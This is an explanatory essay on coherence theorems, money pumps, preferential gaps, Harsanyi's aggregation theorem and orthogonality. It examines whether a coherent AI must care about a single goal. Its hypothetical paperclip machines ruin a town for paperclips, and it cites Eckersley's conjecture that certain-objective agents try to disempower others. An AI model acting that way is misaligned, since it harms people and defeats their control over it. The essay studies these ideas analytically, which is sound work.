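# Coherence and single-mindedness in arguments about AI goals

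## What do coherence theorems require of an agent's preferences?

Coherence theorems are mathematical results about how an agent's preferences fit together. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It shows that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if it gave every outcome a number and picked the action with the highest average. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have used such results since the late 2000s, because they seem to offer a way to predict how a very capable machine will behave before anyone has built one. Discussions of this prediction often use the example of a machine that wants only paperclips and takes the rest of the world apart to make them.

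A slightly different machine might value paperclips a great deal and human welfare a little. It would prefer a large heap of paperclips to a thriving town, but if it got the same heap either way, it would prefer that the town thrive. Does decision theory, the study of rational choice, give this machine any reason to stop caring about the town?

The answer is no. Seeing why takes a few definitions.

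### Preference, utility and expected utility

A preference is a ranking of two options. An agent can prefer X to Y, prefer Y to X, or be indifferent between them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of how AI researchers use these ideas, calls preference a "thin" concept because the ranking doesn't show why one option beats the other. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For the machine above, suppose the heap is worth 100 and a thriving town 1. Having both is then worth 101, the heap with a ruined town 100, the town without the heap 1, and neither 0.

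Actions rarely lead to one certain outcome, so the theory deals in lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains that an agent maximizes expected utility if it always chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probability.

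Suppose the machine needs electricity. It can seize the town's power station, which guarantees the heap of paperclips but ruins the town, for an expected utility of 100. Or it can build its own generator, which leaves the town alone and has a 99.5% chance of working. If the generator fails, there is no heap, but the town still thrives. The expected utility of building is 0.995 × 101 + 0.005 × 1 = 100.5, so the machine builds. It would make the same choice as long as the chance of failure was below 1%. The small weight on the town therefore determines how much risk to its paperclips the machine will accept to spare the town.

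### A money pump

The usual argument that an agent's preferences should be consistent enough to represent with numbers is that an agent without such preferences can lose things it values and get nothing in return.

Suppose an agent has a preference cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The agent holds A and has $100, and each preference is strong enough that it will pay a dollar to act on it. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts and has $99 left. The trader then offers B for C and a dollar, and after that A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts both offers for the same reason. It now holds A again but has $97, and the trader can repeat the same three offers.

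Decision theorists call this a money pump. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a version in which only the last swap costs anything, which is enough for a sure loss. To explain why the agent should mind losing dollars, AI Impacts makes A, B and C fruits that the agent wants and can buy, so losing a dollar also means losing some fruit.

The trouble here comes entirely from the cycle in the agent's preferences. The paperclip machine ranks its four outcomes 101, 100, 1, 0, with no cycle. No trader can lead it back to where it started, because every swap it pays for moves it up the list.

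### The four axioms and the theorem

Acyclic preferences are only part of what von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed. Their axioms, put in plain words, are these:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It always has some verdict.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
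- *Independence.* If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and some third thing to a coin flip between Y and that same third thing. The same goes for any other odds that leave X and Y a chance. The part that the two gambles share makes no difference.
- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the odds of X are good enough, and worse than Y when they are bad enough.

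The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. An agent is coherent when its preferences satisfy the axioms. The utility function is unique up to its scale and zero point. For example, doubling all the machine's utilities and adding 50 gives 252, 250, 52 and 50, and the machine still stops building generators when the chance of failure passes 1%.

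Some writers use the word more loosely. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' preferences, calls preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive, without requiring the other two axioms. Completeness and transitivity are enough to rank outcomes, but the numbers then represent only the ranking. Labels of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would work equally well for the machine's outcomes, and the 1% threshold would have no basis.

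The axioms don't mention paperclips, people or any other subject matter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes expected utility theory, in older philosophical terms, as an account of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to act on the preferences one has and leaves open where those preferences should come from. The paperclip machine chooses by expected utility, so by the theorem it satisfies the axioms, and it would still satisfy them if its utility function were a sum of a thousand terms.

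The axioms do rule out one way of caring a little about the town, which is to treat it purely as a tiebreaker, so that any improvement in paperclip prospects, however slight, outweighs everything that could happen to people. A machine with this preference would seize the power station even if its own generator would fail only once in a billion tries. It ranks a heap with a thriving town first, a heap with a ruined town second, and no heap last. But it would not accept any gamble between the first and last outcomes in place of the second, which violates continuity. A coherent agent with the same ranking must trade paperclips off against welfare, and so must accept a small enough risk to the heap for the town's sake.

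Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the fullest defense of the axioms along these lines, claims compelling money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not against those that violate continuity. The tiebreaker machine, which violates continuity, will sacrifice the whole town to remove a one-in-a-billion risk to its heap. That may look absurd, but the machine gets something it wants in return, and nobody has found a series of trades that leads it back to where it started.

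### From the theorem to a prediction about machines

The theorem is a conditional statement about preferences, and it gives no indication of whether any real machine will meet its conditions. To get a prediction, people add a coherence argument. Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) is one of its main statements. The argument uses the idea of a dominated strategy: a course of action that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about, and better in none. Paying three dollars to end up with the item one already had is a dominated strategy. In outline, the reasoning runs:

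1. Theorems show that an agent which cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

Yudkowsky's essay also suggests, more cautiously, that a superhuman machine might still have some circular preferences, because avoiding all of them is too hard to compute, but that people would be unable to spot them and might as well treat the machine as coherent. Computation remains a standard worry. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern result as the classical coherence theorem, but lists the assumption that agents have unlimited computing power as a serious drawback.

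AI Impacts argues that agents face pressure to become coherent, which is a weaker claim than that they will become coherent. A chance of loss will push an agent toward coherence only if the agent can detect the flaw in its preferences, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, sees the loss as a reason to change, and is able to change. AI Impacts adds that, for all anyone knows, this pressure may often be too weak to matter.

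### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputed the argument's first step. He accepted that the theorems are true but argued that none of the results usually cited shows that agents who fail to maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects axioms to a utility function and contains nothing about losses. The same is true of two later theorems of the same kind, Savage's and Bolker–Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses on sets of bets, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about belief. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the coherence argument because it links dominated strategies to expected utility. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete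 and transitive, which are two of the properties the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

Thornley's case against money-pump arguments centers on completeness. An agent can fail to prefer either of two options without being indifferent between them. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If people were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but many would remain undecided. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An AI could have one between paperclips and people, with no settled view on how many paperclips would make up for harm to people. A single utility function cannot represent such an agent, because unequal utilities would imply a preference, and equal utilities would imply that any small addition breaks the tie.

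There is a money pump for gaps too. The agent holds the egg. A trader offers the album, and since the agent does not prefer the egg to the album, it may accept. The trader then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar, and since the agent does not prefer the album to the egg at that price, it may accept again. It has then paid a dollar to keep its egg. But the agent could have declined either trade without going against any preference. Thornley proposes that an agent that has turned down an option should never later choose anything it likes strictly less than that option. This rule always prevents such losses. Having given up the free egg, the agent refuses the egg that costs a dollar. He argues that an agent that knows what trades are coming and can plan ahead can follow the rule without ever acting against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive. A commenter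 found a case where the rule goes wrong. The agent turns down one gamble for a better one, which then turns out badly. The rule now forbids swapping the poor result for a slightly worsened version of the first gamble, even though the agent would prefer that to what it has. Thornley agreed, and restricted the rule to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved between turning down the option and making the later choice.

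Gustafsson rejects this sort of escape. He thinks that what is rational for an agent at a given point depends only on the options it can still reach, so an option it refused earlier should not matter. Thornley replies by distinguishing what is rational from what machines will do. To predict how advanced machines will behave, one has to claim that they will in fact ignore options they have turned down, and a machine with preferential gaps has a good reason to remember them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further than Thornley and concludes that rationality does not require completeness.

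### The replies

One commenter on Thornley's post called its title "straightforwardly wrong", since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is plainly a theorem and plainly about coherence. He said one could equally claim that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's theorem rests on assumptions. The complaint about the title seems fair. People ordinarily use "coherence theorem" for any result that ties axioms on preferences to a utility function, or ties violations of those axioms to avoidable loss, and several such results exist. But Thornley's objection to the coherence argument still holds. As he replied, the argument's first step is false as stated, whatever people choose to call a coherence theorem.

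The same commenter found completeness "quite reasonable" and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system that lacked it but didn't seem dumb. Another expected a reflective machine, faced with the egg and the album, to put some effort into working out which it valued more. Others proposed a system for which ranking everything would take too much computation, or one that had learned to imitate people, including the gaps in their preferences. People do seem to have such gaps, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments that find them. But ordinary training data could easily hide them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the comparisons used to align AI systems generally force a human to pick one option, with no way to record that the two are incomparable.

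Two commenters, Charlie Steiner and Lucius, objected that decision theory is about outward behavior, and that an agent following Thornley's rule fills the gaps in its preferences as it makes choices, so it will eventually look like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley partly agreed. Once the agent has chosen the egg over the album, he said, it must act as if it preferred the egg to a slightly damaged album. But it can still be undecided between the egg and a slightly improved album, and depending on which choices come up, the gaps may take a very long time to close or never close. He also argued that interpreting behavior requires some assumption about what the preferences are over. Someone who pays to go from vanilla to strawberry to chocolate and back to vanilla is wasting money if they care about flavors, but may be getting what they want if they care about the sequence of trades.

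Thornley's narrow point still holds that avoiding sure losses does not by itself require an agent to have complete preferences. Whether advanced AI will have them anyway remains an open question.

Suppose an AI has no settled preference between paperclips and human welfare, and is under strong pressure to form one. It could give welfare zero value, but the coherence axioms don't favor that exchange rate over any other. AI Impacts describes a creature that has no firm view on whether to trade ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it became more coherent, it would more likely come to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than develop some quite new desire. This is an unproven conjecture about how such changes tend to go, but it fits the mathematics, because completing a set of preferences means settling on an exchange rate.

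### Single-minded in preference, single-minded in behavior

An agent can be single-minded in its preferences, meaning that it values only one feature of the world for its own sake, or in its behavior, meaning that it devotes all its resources to one thing, whatever else it may value. Using the same word for both makes it easy to assume that an agent that pursues only one thing also values only that thing.

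Suppose the paperclip machine has $1,000 to spend. Each dollar spent on wire adds 10 to its utility and each dollar spent on the town's clinic adds 1, however much it has already spent, so it spends all $1,000 on wire. Its accounts would look the same as those of a machine that values only paperclips. The two machines would act differently if each had a switch that would keep the clinic open without using any money, time or wire. The first machine would flip the switch because it also values people a little, while the second would be indifferent.

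## Can a coherent agent care about many things, including human welfare?

So far the paperclip machine has had utilities for only four outcomes. A formula can cover every outcome, and it can make the machine's concern for people far smaller:

U = paperclips + 0.000000001 × human welfare

Let one unit of welfare be a good year of life for one person. A good year for all eight billion people then adds 8 to U, the same as eight paperclips. The machine ranks gambles by their expected U, and it satisfies all four axioms:

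- *Completeness.* Every gamble has an expected U, which is a real number. Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the machine always has a verdict.
- *Transitivity.* If EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) and EU(Y) ≥ EU(Z), then EU(X) ≥ EU(Z).
- *Independence.* Suppose the machine gets X with probability p and some third thing Z otherwise. The expected U of this mixture is p·EU(X) + (1 − p)·EU(Z). Mixing Y with Z in the same way gives p·EU(Y) + (1 − p)·EU(Z). The difference is p·(EU(X) − EU(Y)), because the Z part cancels, and it is positive whenever the machine prefers X to Y.
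- *Continuity.* If EU(X) > EU(Y) > EU(Z), a gamble between X and Z beats Y when the probability of X is above (EU(Y) − EU(Z)) / (EU(X) − EU(Z)), and loses to Y when it is below. That threshold always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so there are odds on either side of it.

To illustrate the last check with numbers, let X be a million paperclips and a good year for everyone (1,000,008), Y the million paperclips alone (1,000,000), and Z nothing at all (0). The machine prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y as long as the chance of Z is below about 8 in a million. The tiebreaker machine would reject the gamble if there were any chance of Z.

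The checks did not depend on the number 0.000000001 or on U having two terms. The size of a weight depends on the units anyway. If one unit of welfare is a good year for all of humanity, the same machine has a weight of 8. The same steps work for any function that gives each outcome a real number, as long as gambles are ranked by the function's average. (This assumes gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, since an average over infinitely many can fail to exist.) The axioms therefore allow any list of values with any positive weights. They also allow a zero or negative weight on welfare, so coherence is not evidence that a machine cares about people.

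### What the number measures

Having a utility function does not mean that an agent wants only one thing, utility. This follows from how decision theorists construct utility numbers.

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) describe someone who likes bananas most, strawberries less, and coconuts least. If a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0, the utility of a strawberry is the probability s at which she is indifferent between a strawberry for sure and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. If s is 0.5, strawberries are halfway up her scale. She wants fruit, and the 0.5 measures how much risk of a coconut she will accept for a chance at a banana.

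Someone could build a machine whose only goal was a high reading on a counter in its own memory. It would be single-minded in its preferences, but because of how that particular machine was built, not because it had a utility function. People easily confuse having a utility function with wanting a high number because AI researchers use "reward" to mean so many things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists some of these meanings: the intrinsic desirability of a state, a biological signal that promotes learning, and a way of marking out a goal.

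### When utility is a sum of terms

Writing U as paperclips plus welfare assumes that a thriving town adds the same value however many paperclips there are, which the axioms don't require. Multi-attribute utility theory studies when such assumptions hold. People usually apply it to decisions with several objectives, such as choosing a design that has to be both cheap and safe. In *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, Panchal teaches it to mechanical engineers using Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

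An agent's utility can be written as a sum of separate terms if its preferences are additively independent, which means it is indifferent between any two gambles that differ only in which results come together. For example, suppose one coin flip gives a machine a heap of paperclips and a thriving town on heads, and no heap and a ruined town on tails. A second coin flip gives it the heap and a ruined town on heads, and no heap and a thriving town on tails. Both gambles offer a 50% chance of the heap and a 50% chance of a thriving town, so a machine with additively independent preferences is indifferent between them.

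It takes one line of algebra to get from there to a sum. Set the utility of no heap and a ruined town at 0. Indifference between the two coin flips means that their expected utilities are equal, and doubling both sides gives

u(heap, thriving) = u(heap, ruined) + u(no heap, thriving)

The first term on the right is what the heap adds and the second is what the town adds. The machine from the earlier examples fits, since 101 = 100 + 1. The decision theorist Fishburn proved a general result of this kind for any number of attributes, which can be anything, including paperclips and welfare.

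Some agents fail the condition. A machine might value its paperclips more when there are people to use them, so that having both the heap and a thriving town is worth 150. The first coin flip is then worth 75 to it and the second still 50.5. No sum of a paperclip term and a town term can represent this machine's preferences, but adding a third term of 49 that counts only when both are present can. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* introduced a weaker condition that allows such interactions. It requires the agent's ranking of gambles over one attribute to stay the same whatever fixed level the other attribute has. The additive function is a special case of the formulas that the paper derives. An agent that fails even the weaker condition can still be coherent, because its utility function still gives every outcome a number, although the function is harder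 to write down.

### Harsanyi's theorem

An agent might also care about the interests of many different people. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) proved that a group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions if each member has coherent preferences, the group's own ranking of gambles is coherent, and that ranking satisfies the Pareto principle. The Pareto principle says that if two gambles are equally good for every member, they are equally good for the group, and if one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better for the group.

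Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this using an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. The group's utility is 1 if both get bananas, 0 if both get coconuts, and x if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

In one coin flip, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so both are indifferent between the flips. By the Pareto principle, the group is indifferent too. If the group values both people getting their fruit at x and both getting coconuts at 0, the first flip is worth x/2. The second is worth half the sum of the value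 of Ann's apple alone and the value of Bob's strawberry alone, so x must equal that sum.

Now let w be the group's utility when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with probability a of a banana, and Bob has a coconut in either case, so Ann's apple alone is worth a × w to the group. If v is the group's utility when Bob gets the banana and Ann the coconut, Bob's strawberry alone is worth s × v. Therefore

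x = w·a + v·s

The argument uses the same pair of coin flips as additive independence. An agent that cares about paperclips and people may or may not mind which results come together, but a group that respects unanimity must be indifferent between the flips if all its members are.

The theorem does not determine how much each person counts. *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey’s Aggregation Theorem* states the result with strict Pareto, which makes every weight positive, but Ann's could be 0.999 and Bob's 0.001. Harsanyi's original version assumed only the indifference half of the principle, which allows a weight to be zero or negative. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, showed that if the Pareto conditions fail by no more than some fixed amount, the group's utility still stays within half that amount of a weighted sum.

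Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the sum need not measure well-being, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think he is right. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with 0 have about 3.2, even though total well-being is 10 in both cases. So a coherent group can give priority to people who are badly off, and the theorem still applies to it.

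Harsanyi required the group's ranking to depend only on its members' interests, and the paperclip machine's ranking does not. Even if nobody in the town has any use for a billion paperclips, the machine will still pursue them, and will sometimes choose an outcome that is worse for every person. This violates the Pareto principle, but the machine is still coherent. An AI whose utility function gave weight only to people's interests could also be coherent, but someone would have to give it those values, because the coherence axioms don't supply them.

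### Reason and the content of desires

The idea that rationality doesn't determine what one desires is much older than decision theory. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. People can use reason to learn what exists and what causes what, but a desire, which Hume called a "passion," has to supply the motive. In his view, a passion is contrary to reason only when it rests on a false belief about what exists or which means will work. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to choose his own ruin to spare a complete stranger slight uneasiness.

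Hume's claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger is usually remembered because it resembles the paperclip maximizer. His other example matters just as much: it is not contrary to reason to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort. On Hume's view, reason forbids neither monstrous nor generous preferences. Decision theory is somewhat stricter, since it rules out some combinations of preferences, such as cycles, but it doesn't restrict what any single preference is about.

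Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, drew on Hume to support what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The thesis allows a very intelligent machine to have human-like values. Bostrom warned that this doesn't make such a machine easy to build, and he thought it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like counting the grains of sand on a beach, calculating the digits of pi or maximizing paperclips.

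Not every philosopher accepts Hume's view. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Offered the choice on a Monday, he would take agony the next day over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, even if it fitted with the man's others. It may be, but the man's preferences on Monday can satisfy all four axioms, with a weight of zero on Tuesday's pain. Bostrom took no position on whether Parfit was right, but pointed out that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which are the abilities that matter for what a machine will do. If Parfit is right, rationality requires more than coherence, and a lack of concern for people might be irrational even in a coherent agent.

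### One scale and one value

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether everything worth wanting is ultimately worth wanting for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines monists as those who hold that there is only one ultimate value, such as pleasure, and pluralists as those who hold that there are several, which don't reduce to one another. A monist who takes pleasure to be the one ultimate value thinks the beauty of painting a picture and the knowledge gained from reading a book are good only for the pleasure they bring, while a pluralist can value beauty and knowledge for themselves.

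A utility function can put everything on one scale without implying that only one thing has value. The philosopher James Griffin argued that there can be a "super-scale" without a "super-value". People can rank a good conversation above a good meal, and say roughly how many meals they would give up for it, without supposing that both contain different amounts of some third thing. Bernard Williams similarly argued that people can weigh a building's look against its cost even though beauty isn't a kind of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that Griffin's scale, which he described as worth to one's life, is really a super-value under another name. That is a problem for a theory of what makes things good, but not for a utility function, because decision theorists build the scale from the agent's rankings and needn't claim that the rankings come from anything deeper.

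Coherence does put some demands on a pluralist. Ruth Chang calls things incommensurable if no common unit allows precise comparison between them, and incomparable if they can't be ranked at all. Completeness rules out incomparable options, and the four axioms together imply precise rates of exchange. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is therefore right that representing an agent with a utility function assumes its values are commensurable. Its example is someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a materially secure one with no political freedom. If that person has a preferential gap between the two, no single utility function fits them. But a coherent pluralist facing the same choice could value freedom and security each for its own sake and still have an exact rate for trading one against the other.

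A similar limit applies to the idea, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, that no quantity of lower pleasures can outweigh a higher one. If each extra doughnut adds the same positive amount of utility, enough doughnuts will outweigh any book. A coherent agent can avoid this if each doughnut adds less than the last and the total never reaches the value of the book. It will still prefer enough doughnuts for certain to a tiny chance of the book. An agent that would take any chance of the book, however small, over any number of doughnuts violates continuity, as the tiebreaker machine does.

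### Eckersley's objection

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have utility functions at all. He worked at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. His argument starts from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Philosophers in this field have proved that some very appealing principles can't all be true. One such theorem, from Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four:

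- *Quality.* Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members all have very low positive welfare.
- *Dominance addition.* Making everyone better off and adding extra people with positive welfare does not make things worse.
- *Inequality aversion.* Given a well-off group, there is some larger number of badly-off people such that it would be at least as good for everyone in the combined population to have the same welfare, even at a level only a little above that of the badly-off.
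- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two equal populations are the same size, the one where everybody has higher welfare is better.

To see the conflict, suppose the population that the quality principle requires is a million people at welfare 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding a hundred million people at 1 is no worse, by dominance addition. Putting all 101 million people at 2 is then at least as good, by inequality aversion (if a hundred million extra people aren't enough for this, a larger number will be). Raising them all to 3 is better, by egalitarian dominance. But 3 is still very low, so by the quality principle the original million were at least as good as this last population. The comparisons therefore form a circle that includes a strict improvement.

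Eckersley considered several ways out, including combining the competing objectives with fixed weights, but he thought this would fail for total and average well-being. Suppose a population's score is its total welfare plus ten million times its average. The million people at 100 then score 1.1 billion and the 101 million at 3 score only 333 million, as the quality principle requires. But a billion people at 3 score 3.03 billion, because the average hardly affects the score once the population is large enough. He also thought that learning the objective from human feedback wouldn't help, because a complete ranking learned from people must break one of the principles, just as a handwritten one must.

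This makes it hard to write down a good objective, because any complete and transitive ranking of populations will conflict with at least one strong intuition, and people don't agree on which one to give up. But it doesn't show that utility functions with several terms are incoherent. The circular ranking comes from accepting all four principles together. The function that adds total and average welfare avoids the circle by giving up the quality principle, and it passes the same four checks as U did because it assigns a real number to every population. Valuing fewer things doesn't avoid the theorem, since total welfare alone also violates the quality principle.

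Eckersley's own remedy was to leave some comparisons open. An AI could have a partial ranking, with gaps of the kind Thornley described. Eckersley proved that at least two comparisons in the circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. Or the AI could have probabilities over complete rankings. In a circle of n comparisons, at least one must then have at least a 1/n chance of being violated, which is 25% in the example above. If all four chances were lower, they would add up to less than 100%, leaving some chance that all four principles held together, which the theorem rules out.

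The partial ranking gives up completeness, so arguing for it means arguing for deliberately building a machine that isn't fully coherent. Such a machine could still weigh different interests. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended Harsanyi's result to people and groups whose preferences have gaps, using a set of utility functions instead of one. It is harder to say what a machine should do when it faces options it hasn't ranked. Eckersley suggested doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random or searching for a clearly better option, among other things, and admitted that none of these was ideal.

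Eckersley also conjectured that an agent with a mathematically certain, open-ended objective will in almost all cases try to disempower other agents, while one whose objective is uncertain will leave them alone unless they probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He offered no proof, but supported the conjecture with a comparison to totalitarian politics, which has often rested on claims of moral certainty. The conjecture depends on how certain the objective is, regardless of how many goals it includes, so a machine with a thousand values and an exact weight for each would be as certain, in his sense, as one whose only goal was to make paperclips.

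## Which preferences does a money pump give an agent reason to change?

A machine that satisfies the axioms can keep a small concern for people without violating them, but a machine with a preference cycle has to change at least one of its preferences to become coherent. If its concern for people is weak, that might look like the easiest one to give up. Drawing the preferences helps show whether the cycle gives the machine any reason to do so.

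### Drawing preferences as arrows

We can draw an agent's preferences as a diagram, with a dot for each outcome and an arrow from x to y whenever the agent likes x at least as much as y. An arrow in only one direction means a strict preference, arrows in both directions mean indifference, and no arrow means a preferential gap.

A strict preference for x over y is part of a cycle exactly when you can follow the arrows from y, the outcome the agent likes less, back to x.

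Some preferences break the transitivity axiom without forming a cycle. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) gives the example of an agent that prefers a to b and b to c, but doesn't rank a against c. No series of trades, each for something the agent prefers, can bring it back to where it started. Assigning 2 to a, 1 to b and 0 to c gives the preferred option the higher number in both of the agent's preferences.

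A cycle can also contain only one strict preference, with indifference at every other step. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. A trader could swap the drinker's three lumps for two, then the two for one, and then charge for the return to three. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, point out that an agent that accepts any swap that leaves it no worse off can avoid such a pump if and only if its preferences contain no cycle with at least one strict preference.

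The drinker could refuse swaps that bring no improvement. Gustafsson responds by making one of the two cups slightly worse in some other respect, which should make an indifferent drinker prefer the other cup. Doing this around the whole cycle makes every preference in it strict. His argument against these cycles doesn't assume completeness, so an agent can't avoid the argument just by having gaps in its preferences elsewhere.

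### Suzumura's theorem

As Bossert and Suzumura explain, the economist Kotaro Suzumura proved in 1976 that some complete and transitive ordering of the outcomes keeps all of an agent's strict preferences if and only if none of them lies in a cycle. Szpilrajn had published a similar theorem in 1930, but it applied only to preferences that were already transitive.

For a finite number of outcomes, the proof is a recipe for building the ordering:

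1. Wherever a route leads from x to y, add a direct arrow from x to y. This can't cancel a strict preference, because that would take a route from the less preferred outcome back to the more preferred one.
2. Put outcomes with arrows in both directions between them on the same rung of a ladder.
3. Find a rung that no arrow enters from another rung. There must be one, since otherwise someone could follow the arrows backward forever, and with finitely many rungs would eventually go around in a circle.
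4. Put that rung at the top, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

Conversely, if an ordering ranks x strictly above y, there can be no route from y back to x, because by transitivity such a route would make y at least as good as x.

The theorem also shows that an agent with transitive preferences can fill a gap in them either way. A corollary in *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) is that if such an agent doesn't already like b at least as much as a, some complete ordering keeps its preferences and puts a strictly above b. If the agent hasn't ranked the two at all, another such ordering puts b strictly above a. So a machine with no view on whether a slightly larger heap of paperclips is worth a ruined town can settle the question either way and keep the preferences it already has.

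Gorno and Monteiro show that if the outcomes can be put in a list, even an infinite one, the absence of these cycles is enough to guarantee that they can be numbered so that a strictly preferred outcome always gets the higher number. Such a numbering may not exist when there are too many outcomes to list, for example when two quantities vary continuously and the second only breaks ties in the first.

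### A concern for welfare outside the cycle

Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an online explainer, illustrates a cycle with someone who prefers onion pizza (A) to pineapple (B), pineapple to mushroom (C), and mushroom to onion. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes clear that the dispute isn't about taste, since one person can like onion and another pineapple without either being wrong.

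Now suppose each outcome also includes a town's welfare, which is 1 if the town thrives and 0 if it is ruined. There are six outcomes, from (A,1), an onion pizza and a thriving town, to (C,0), a mushroom pizza and a ruined town.

Suppose a cautious machine compares two outcomes only when they differ in one respect. When the town's welfare is the same in both, the machine has the circular preferences over toppings. That gives three preferences between outcomes where the town thrives and three between outcomes where it is ruined. When the topping is the same, the machine prefers the town to thrive, which gives three more. It doesn't compare (A,1), topping A with a thriving town, with (C,0), topping C with a ruined one, because both the topping and the town's welfare differ.

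The machine's preference for (A,1) over (A,0) does not lie in a cycle. The arrows from (A,0) lead to (B,0), then (C,0), then back to (A,0). They never reach a thriving town, because the machine never likes an outcome with a ruined town at least as much as one with a thriving town. The same is true for the other toppings, so none of the three welfare preferences lies in a cycle. All six topping preferences do.

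The machine can repair its preferences by no longer preferring mushroom to onion, both when the town thrives and when it is ruined. The other seven preferences contain no cycle, so by Suzumura's theorem some complete ordering keeps them all. In fact several do. Two of them, from best to worst, are

(A,1), (B,1), (C,1), (A,0), (B,0), (C,0)

and

(A,1), (A,0), (B,1), (B,0), (C,1), (C,0).

The first ordering puts the town ahead of any topping, and the second does the opposite. The machine still has to decide how much toppings matter compared with the town, but under every ordering that keeps the seven preferences, it wants the town to thrive whenever the topping is the same.

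So far the machine has gone around its cycle without giving anything up, but a trader profits only if the machine gives up something. Gustafsson calls a version of an option a "souring" if it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. For example, having an onion pizza and one penny less is a souring of having an onion pizza. An agent could avoid every money pump by never giving up anything to make a trade. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up some small amount to get it.

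If the cautious machine would pay a penny for a better topping, the trader can take its pennies. The town is safer because the machine has no preference between (A,1) and (C,0), so it might accept (C,0) in exchange for (A,1) but can also refuse.

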